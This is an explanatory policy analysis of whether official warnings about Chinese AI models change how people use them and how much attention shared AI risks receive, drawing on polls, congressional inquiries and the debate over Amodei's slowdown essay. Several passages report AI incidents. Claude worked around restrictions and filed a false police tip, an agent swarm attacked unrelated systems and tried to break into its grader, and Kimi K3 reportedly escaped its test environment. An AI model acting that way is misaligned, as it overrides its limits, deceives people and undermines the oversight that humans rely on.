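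Requests processed are a better measure of use than downloads, because an automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a company that downloads a model once can run it all day. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, published a study of its traffic in late 2025. Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of weekly volume in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year. In April 2026, CNAS published figures of 1% and 30% of global AI workloads, which resemble the low and high points of this series. If CNAS's figures come from the OpenRouter study, the 30% describes the best weeks of one service whose customers tend to compare models, and the world share was probably well below that.

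Use also varies a great deal by country. Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but little of it in North America or Western Europe. The low Western share might reflect the warnings, or just the head start of ChatGPT and its rivals. The high shares are easier to explain, because the main American developers don't offer their chatbots in Belarus, Cuba or Russia.

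### What the American companies did

On 29 April 2026 the House chairmen wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had publicly called Alibaba's Qwen model "fast and cheap", according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees wrote to DoorDash in July. All three companies handed over documents and briefed committee staff.

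IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the answers from Airbnb and DoorDash, which show that both companies used Chinese models widely. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, which was one of their main worries when they wrote to Airbnb.

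DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. It therefore didn't depend on most of the models it was still using, and may have kept them for their price and quality. Bot Mutiny reports that in the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

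Anysphere is the one company that signalled a change. It told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to the House report quoted in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). This is a fairly weak promise, since a company can explore something for years. Commercial interests could also explain it. In July, *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor was about to launch its own model with SpaceX's AI business, to compete with the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. A company whose new owner makes AI models would have good reason to stop using Moonshot's, even if no legislator had written to it.

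The letters probably had some effect, because "geopolitical risk" for Anysphere includes the risk of more letters. SpaceX also sells a great deal to the American government, and the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. That would make a warning more persuasive to SpaceX than to a food delivery company, whatever either thinks of the model.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told The Record that companies would always ignore security to save money at the start. If he is right, they will change their behavior only when a rule requires it. DoorDash's conduct is consistent with his view, but the company could instead have read the warning, noticed that its servers were in America, and decided that most of the risk didn't apply.

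Buyers outside the US have less reason to listen to Congress. The Indian AI company Sarvam started selling access to Chinese models the same week the House report came out (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

### Americans on banning TikTok

The best series of polls on a foreign product is about TikTok. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, repeatedly asked adults whether they would support or oppose a US government ban on the app, with "not sure" as an option.

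| Dates | Adults asked | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 3,576 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| September–October 2023 | 8,842 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| July–August 2024 | 10,658 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
| February–March 2025 | 5,123 | 34% | 32% | 33% |

Support for a ban fell by 16 points in two years, far more than sampling error could produce, even though the warnings continued. Congress passed the law against the app in April 2024 and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and support was lower after each of these events than in 2023.

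Donald Trump's reversal on TikTok can't have started the fall in support for a ban, though many people have attributed the fall to him. Support had already dropped by 12 of the 16 points by the autumn of 2023. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, came out against a ban in March 2024 and opened an account that June. Support fell most among Republicans, from 60% to 39%, but it also fell among Democrats, from 43% to 30%. Trump's change of mind may have kept Republican support from recovering.

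TikTok's growth explains only a little of the fall in support for a ban. In the 2025 poll, 12% of TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45% of non-users. According to Pew, the share of American adults who used the app rose from 33% in 2023 to 37% in 2025. If nothing else had changed, that 4-point rise, multiplied by the 33-point gap between the groups, would have cut support by about 1.3 points.

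The first poll may have been unusual because of its timing. Pew conducted it from 20 to 26 March 2023, and on the 23rd TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, faced hours of hostile questions in Congress, which received wide news coverage. If so, the warnings did move opinion, but only while they dominated the news. The shift was also mostly towards doubt at first, with "not sure" gaining seven points and opposition gaining five between March and the autumn of 2023.

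Poll results on a TikTok ban depend almost as much on the wording of the question and the answers offered as on the date. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked about a nationwide ban in January 2024 and offered "neither" as a choice; 31% were in favour and 35% against. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of about 1,000 adults three months later found 50% in favour and 32% against. The law had just passed, which might have raised support, but Pew found only 32% in favour that summer. Officials who want a ban and TikTok's lobbyists could therefore each cite a poll that supports their case. Only changes within a single poll series, with the same wording, are much use as evidence of whether warnings affect opinion.

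In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 58% of respondents also agreed that China uses TikTok to influence American opinion. So some people accepted the warning but didn't support the remedy. Congress passed the law anyway, since the warnings only had to persuade a few hundred legislators.

### Which government do people trust on AI?

Pollsters have asked much more often about TikTok than about Chinese chatbots, but in early 2025 Pew interviewed about 32,000 adults in 25 countries about how much they trusted several governments to regulate AI effectively. The median shares across countries who expressed trust were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States, 27% for China and 55% for people's own government.

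These figures suggest that American warnings about Chinese AI have a modest advantage over Chinese warnings about American AI. They also suggest that neither government is very persuasive, since most people in the typical country don't trust either of them on this subject. The same warning from Brussels might be more persuasive. One round of polling can't show whether the warnings influenced people's answers. Pew also conducted its interviews during the first DeepSeek bans and the start of Trump's tariffs, either of which could have affected the results.

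Public opinion of a country can also change for reasons unrelated to its products. Pew found that 77% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in spring 2025, down from 81% a year earlier, and that the share calling China an enemy had fallen from 42% to 33%. Someone who becomes less hostile to China will probably worry less about a Chinese app, even if the warnings about it are just as strong.

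### Experiments on how a warning is worded

Survey experiments show randomly chosen groups different messages and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, any large difference in their answers can be attributed to the messages. Experiments that vary the wording of a warning about a foreign AI product are hard to find, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of AI policy and foreign investment.

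*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. One group read a nationalist argument that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read that AI posed risks to all humanity, and a fourth read nothing. Everyone then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether they agreed that it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

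The nationalist message made little difference. Only the message about the dangers of an arms race had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27%. People also saw less conflict than officials do between cooperating with China and investing more in the military, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment.

The result is discouraging for officials who warn of a Chinese lead, but the nationalist message may have contained nothing Americans hadn't already heard. The participants also had nothing at stake. A manager choosing a model for a bank has to think about who will take the blame, and a short paragraph in a survey can't reproduce that concern. The experiment is also from 2018, years before most Americans had used a chatbot.

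Adam Chilton, Helen Milner and Dustin Tingley ran experiments in the United States and China for *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment* (2020), asking people to judge proposals by foreign companies to buy domestic ones and varying the details. Opposition was stronger when the foreign company's home country had its own barriers to such purchases. This is relevant to the Quincy Institute's idea of reciprocity over apps. In both countries, a complaint about unfair treatment might win as much public support as a claim about danger, and it has the advantage that anyone can check it.

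### Evidence from China

Chinese consumers sometimes respond to a foreign warning by buying more of the product. In the third quarter of 2019, soon after the United States blacklisted Huawei, the company shipped 66% more phones in China than a year earlier and took 42% of the market, according to the research firm Canalys, while its main rivals all lost market share. Like most of the cases above, the surge reflects both opinion and supply. Patriotic feeling is the usual explanation, but Huawei had also shifted its marketing towards China because it could no longer sell phones with Google's apps abroad.

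Surveys in China are harder to interpret. Foreign organisations have to work through licensed Chinese firms, which need official approval for the questions, and people may not want to disagree with the government in front of an interviewer. Surveys that ask directly usually find that more than 90% of people support the government. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured how much people hide their views by using list experiments, in which nobody has to reveal an opinion about any single statement.

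In this method, half of the people see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus "I support the party". Everyone says only how many they agree with. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, the extra statement added 0.6 on average, so about 60% of people support the party. Carter, Carter and Schick found support between 50% and 70%, and thought even that might be too high.

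The same gap could affect any question about American AI. If 80% of people in a Chinese poll agreed that Nvidia's chips were unsafe, some of them would be repeating the answer state media had told them was right. Behavior is better evidence. Programmers kept using Claude Code through VPNs and resellers, and the internet companies kept asking for H200s, though neither group is typical of the Chinese public.

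### Who responds?

Government offices respond most reliably because officials can order their own staff to remove a product. Device bans are therefore common, but they are weak evidence that the warnings persuade anyone. Large companies respond when a warning raises the chance of a fine, a lost contract or a summons, so a firm with federal customers is likely to move sooner than one without. Companies that can meet the stated objection cheaply, as Airbnb did by using American servers, may feel they have done enough.

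Consumers have mostly kept using the products they were warned about. More Americans were using TikTok after five years of official warnings than before the warnings began. Partisans respond more to their own leaders than to the agencies, although the TikTok polls suggest that voters in both parties also lose interest when the subject leaves the news.

These are inferences from messy cases, and a few better-designed studies could replace them. CAISI's assessments offer a natural test because their findings differed. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models had. If developers were responding to the findings, downloads of GLM and DeepSeek models should have diverged after publication, compared with Chinese models that CAISI never tested. If downloads of all Chinese models rose or fell together, developers were reacting to price or nationality, and the findings had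 little effect.

A survey experiment could separate the effect of a product's flaw from the effect of its country of origin. Researchers would describe the same flaw, in the same words, in a product from an American, a Chinese or a French company, and ask people whether they would still buy it. A comparison group would read about a product without a flaw. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25% in the share who would buy, each group needs about 1,250 people. Recruiting that many is easy among the general public but very hard among procurement managers, so each manager would have to make several choices to reduce the number needed.

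The most realistic study would need help from an agency that runs a vulnerability database, such as China's or its American counterpart. The next time the agency tells companies to update a foreign program, it could send them all the same technical details and instructions on the same day, so that nobody is left exposed. Half of the messages, chosen at random, would also name the maker's home country. The agency could then count how many recipients in each half installed the fixed version and how many removed the program. The difference between the halves would be the effect of naming the country.

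## What the warnings do to public understanding of AI risks

Warnings about foreign AI products can change what people think the risks are, even if they don't change what people buy. An American nurse who has repeatedly heard that Chinese chatbots are unsafe may keep using an American one and conclude that AI risk is a foreign problem. Or she may first learn about agent hijacking from those warnings and start to wonder about the AI tool her own hospital uses.

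Crowding out is the hypothesis that warnings about foreign products draw attention away from the risks all AI shares. It is easier to ask where a product was made than how it behaves when nobody is watching, so people stop at the first question. Legislators and journalists have limited time, and attention to Beijing's influence leaves them less for faults that every model has. People may also learn to discount warnings. If a government keeps issuing them for advantage, its citizens may come to trust it no more than they would a rival, even when it warns about a danger at home.

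The attention hypothesis predicts that warnings about foreign models can also teach the public about risks in domestic ones. Ministers who would ignore an abstract risk will fund testing when the model comes from a rival. The testers need a comparison, so they test domestic models too, and their methods work on both. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek reported that Chinese models were easy to hijack, but its figures also showed that attackers sometimes succeeded against American ones.

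Officials who read test reports might learn more about AI in general, while people who see only headlines about the warnings might just come to fear a particular country.

### Which dangers depend on the maker's country?

Crowding out would do little harm if the dangers really were foreign. For the six kinds of danger that officials allege, nationality matters unevenly.

| Danger | What depends on the maker's country | What any country's product might do |
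|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Which government can demand the data | Send out more than users agreed to |
| Remote control or shutdown | Which government can order it | Carry the means, such as automatic updates |
| Content control | Whether a state censor sets the rules | Pick up a slant from its training text |
| Weak safeguards | Very little | Help people who ask for something harmful |
| Dangerous capability | Very little | Find and attack flaws in software |
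| Misalignment | Nothing that anyone has shown | Act against its instructions |

In the top half of the table, nationality determines who gives the orders. In the bottom half, the outcome depends mostly on how the developer trained the model and whether it published the weights, though nationality can still be a useful clue. In 2025, a buyer who knew only that a model was Chinese would have been right to suspect weak safeguards, because DeepSeek's were weak. But this clue becomes outdated, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest, and it doesn't help a buyer predict how an American model behaves.

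Misalignment is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

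No foreign government was involved when Claude misled the police. Anthropic had no reason to train it to do so and published an account of the incident against its own interest, so the usual doubts about a rival's warning don't apply. The harm was small, but a coding agent that works around a restriction could do more damage inside a bank than on a tip line.

Claude was not the only American example that year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Compared with these incidents, the reported escape of Kimi K3 that Ro Khanna raised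 in August looks like another case of a problem the industry shares, but a reader who saw only Khanna's letter could easily have taken it for a defect particular to Chinese models.

### How "safety" gave way to "security"

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same month. On 14 February 2025, three days after a summit in Paris that had dropped "safety" from its title, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

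In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But in the same announcement he made national security the centre's main work, directing it to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems" for security risks and to look for backdoors in the adversaries' models.

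These changes fit crowding out in some respects. Bias and fairness are problems for models from every country, and both bodies moved away from them. In late 2024, the American institute, under its old name, worked with the British institute to publish joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American institute's most prominent assessments since then have been of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison.

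There is also evidence that the warnings draw attention to AI risks. In February 2025, news outlets reported that layoffs were expected to gut the American institute, but that May the leaders of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to expand it. The institute had looked dispensable when its focus was safety, and it survived as a security body with a rival to study. The British institute kept working on misalignment after its renaming, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The change of name looks more like a change of emphasis, since the institute dropped some shared risks and put more money into another.

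China has had no similar change of wording, because *anquan* already means both "safety" and "security". Guo and Zhang compared the words around it with the words around "safety" in other governments' documents. Their texts include the EU's AI Act, the American executive order on AI of October 2023 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program first joined set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms. It then slid a 15-word window along the text, recorded which terms appeared in it together, and discarded the weakly linked pairs. This produced a network for each government, in which the researchers looked for the terms with the most connections and for those connected to other well-connected terms.

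The EU network centres on certification, with terms such as "conformity assessment" and "notified body", a laboratory that approves products. The American one centres on areas of life where AI might do harm, such as education, employment and finance, and the Chinese one on generated content and its labels. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, which would make agreement very difficult even if all three wanted it.

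That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers used a 15-word window that moves one word at a time, so a single use of a word appears in 15 windows. "Robustness", the term closest to "safety" in the American documents, appears in 15 windows, so it probably occurs there only once. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, or about nine times. "Health" appears in 975 EU windows, or at least 65 times, which makes that result much firmer, though the AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" so often that a drafting habit may explain much of it. The researchers also acknowledge that the rules and strategies they studied may differ from what officials do in practice.

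If the Chinese result holds up, shared risks could disappear from view without anyone manipulating anything. When an American researcher warns Chinese officials about AI safety, they may think the researcher means public order, which the Chinese government thinks it already handles.

### Does talk of security block regulation?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri describes a legal form of crowding out, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Officials fear that a rival country will dominate AI, so they treat any rule that slows domestic companies as an advantage for the rival. The rival's officials reason the same way, and both countries end up with powerful models and few safeguards. His main example is a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but which never became law. Its supporters warned that without it the country would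 lose the race to China.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice fails even as security policy, because it rests on three false assumptions:

- *Speed produces a lasting lead.* He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- *Rules slow companies down.* He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.
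- *Deregulation makes a country safer.* In his view it removes the very protections that limit disinformation, such as labels showing where content came from, and the screening of DNA orders that helps to keep biological weapons out of reach.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found a related pattern in six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from industry, and participants described other approaches to regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American. The hearings predate the warnings about DeepSeek, so those warnings can't have started this practice. Leach identified themes by reading the testimony, and a reader more sympathetic to the industry might have found others.

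The best reply to Abiri is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Anthropic has argued that if the United States and its allies stopped others from evading export controls and distilling their models, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also help them engage Chinese experts on safety. A country that is 18 months ahead can spend six months on testing and stay in front, while a country that is only four months ahead can't. Judging by the British estimate of the gap in hacking ability, the United States doesn't currently have a large enough lead, at least in that field.

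Abiri argues that a lead lasting only months is not worth any permanent loss of safety, but an official determined to stay ahead takes the same short lead to mean there is no time for rules.

Abiri's argument is weaker where the danger is itself a security threat. The June 2026 order on classified testing would be hard to explain without the fear of cyberattacks. Talk of security may well block rules on privacy or discrimination while promoting tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

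### September 2026: a call to slow down becomes an argument about China

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because models were helping to build their successors. His second was that the OpenAI incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

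He proposed three steps, which countries and companies need not take in strict order:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

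Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Although it was not mainly about China, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose “grave danger” to the United States and the world. He asked Washington to keep China from buying advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and also wanted action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He believed these measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

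In the essay, Amodei therefore asked China to cooperate on slowing AI while asking Washington to hold China back. He reasons that democracies can safely slow down only if the country behind them can't use the pause to overtake them. This is coherent as strategy, but it gives Beijing little reason to join. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop, but finds a deeper contradiction, since it is not obvious why the leading country would keep control of AI if AI may escape human control.

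The Chinese reply came within two days. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. It quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who called the proposals "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile" and pointed out that seeking China's help conflicts with slowing it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Chinese open models were taking business from companies like Anthropic. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an ordinary company into "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

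Xiao and Liu were right that Anthropic stood to gain, but that has no bearing on whether a swarm of agents attacked computers that nobody had told it to attack. The claim about the attack was the part of the essay most relevant to Chinese readers, whose companies are building agents too.

On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the essay. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) quotes him saying that “fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition” would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Stan's article also reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of American “technological hegemony”. But the ministry seems to have been talking about distillation, because the Global Times report that Stan cites describes a ministry statement on that subject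 from days before the essay. Readers could easily have concluded that two ministries had attacked Amodei's plan.

Chen Yixin's article on AI risks appeared that weekend, the day after the essay. Rao (2026) covers both in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. The Chinese government was warning that AI threatened political, economic and social stability while it dismissed an American proposal to slow AI down.

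President Trump rejected the proposal for the opposite reason. On the day Guo spoke, Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. This is almost exactly the argument Abiri describes. Qi's article, in Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought Amodei and his American opponents were on the same side, since both wanted to contain China.

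Within a week, Global Times had described the essay as a plan to hold China back, and a British commentator had called it a gift to China (Leavy, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*). Both focused on which country would gain and said much less about whether agents really were slipping out of control. Global Times did concede, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), that legitimate safety concerns require global discussion, but it argued that the American companies were not seriously attempting one, because they were still buying computing power and preparing to sell shares.

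The episode is the best single piece of evidence for crowding out, but it doesn't show that hostile language alone did the damage. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, blamed Amodei's wording and cited research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against a common threat. The writer admitted that the research was about the public, not leaders. Trump might well have rejected a proposed slowdown even if it hadn't mentioned China, and Beijing would have objected to the chip controls even if Amodei had asked for them politely.

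In AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao, who studies security at Tsinghua University, said China worries that security “may be used as a tool to restrict its technological development”. Once a government sees a safety proposal as a move against it, even a sound proposal becomes hard to discuss, as with Guo's answer to Amodei. But Sun also thought the two countries were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks, which made cooperation more urgent.

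### Signs that the warnings draw attention

The same AFP report contains some of the best evidence against crowding out. Chinese policymakers had concentrated on immediate concerns such as deepfakes and child safety, but were now taking the hacking abilities of advanced models much more seriously. A small team in California had recently said it had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program, that could compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. Kevin Xu, who runs a US technology hedge fund, said that AI agents acting without human oversight “would rank very high” among Beijing's concerns.

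An AI agent acting without oversight is close to misalignment, which is a shared risk. If rivalry had drawn attention away from such risks, Beijing should be thinking about them less. But rivalry may not be why Beijing is thinking about them more. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, attributed the change to jumps in capability, incidents that served as "warning shots", and the speed at which AI was automating its own development. Chinese officials would have noticed those things even if they had been on excellent terms with Washington.

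The British-American test of Kimi K3 fits the attention hypothesis better. Both governments had a strategic reason to examine a Chinese model quickly, and their report measured it on the same scale as the best American models, which did better. Someone who read the report out of concern about China could therefore learn about the risk of hacking by AI in general.

The warnings also had diplomatic results. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' meeting in September. When Trump hosted Xi that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with a White House accord that encouraged companies to bring in outside evaluators.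 The two governments agreed to talk despite Guo's anger and Trump's insult, though a hotline falls far short of an agreement to slow AI development.

### What the public thinks of the risks

If warnings about foreign products crowded out concern about AI in general, polls should show less of that concern as the warnings multiplied. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

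| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose by 14 points in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It barely changed between 2024 and June 2025, a period that included the first American bans on DeepSeek and regular official statements about Chinese AI. This is evidence against a strong version of either hypothesis. But sampling error could hide a small effect, and the warnings could have changed what people worry about without changing how many worry.

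In Pew's 2025 polling of 25 countries, about half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Several South Korean ministries had just blocked DeepSeek, and their warnings evidently did not cause general alarm about AI. But South Koreans may have been enthusiastic about AI long before the warnings, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the warnings changed.

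Americans don't seem to share their leaders' view that the AI race justifies having fewer rules. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Republicans also favoured the rules by a large margin. In October 2026, a month after the argument over Amodei's essay, AP-NORC reported that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Trump and Johnson had not persuaded the public that slowing down served foreign interests, although people who want slower AI may still vote for politicians who don't.

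These polls suggest that any crowding out happens more among politicians than among voters. The public may also think about AI differently. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main debates, none of them about nationality: how developers create AI, what kind of mind it has, if any, and how people should use it, including whether to slow it down. The data end in 2024, however, and nationality may have become a fourth main debate since then.

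### How to tell the two hypotheses apart

Polls of general concern about AI can't show which hypothesis is right, because the hypotheses differ mainly over which countries' AI people worry about. The hypotheses make opposite predictions about how people and governments treat domestic AI.

| What to observe | If crowding out is stronger | If attention is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Americans' worry about American models after a warning about a Chinese one | Falls | Rises |
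| Governments' published tests of models made at home | Become rarer | Become more common |
| News reports of a domestic AI incident | Treat it as one company's blunder | Ask whether other models do the same |
| Response to a safety proposal from a rival | Officials discuss its motive | Officials test its claims |

A survey experiment could measure the effect in the top row. One group of Americans would read that testers had hijacked a Chinese model, another would read the same report without the model's maker being named, and a third would read nothing. All three would then say how worried they were about American models. If half of the third group were worried, each group would need about 1,600 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point shift. The most important comparison is between the two reports, because it isolates the effect of the word "Chinese". Researchers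 should run the same experiment in China with an American model, ideally with a method that lets people hide their individual answers.

Researchers could study news coverage by comparing reports of Claude's false tip with reports of Kimi K3's escape from its test environment, and counting how many mention that models from other countries have behaved similarly. The incidents aren't identical, so adding more as companies disclose them would help.

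The hotline may provide the most revealing evidence of whether governments still treat AI risk as something foreign. A government that uses it only to complain about the other country's models does. If Washington reported an incident like the one at OpenAI, or Beijing reported one involving an agent from Alibaba or Moonshot, it would be admitting that its own country's models can fail in ways that matter to the other. The governments may keep such calls secret, but they could publish the number of reports each year and how many concerned their own companies.
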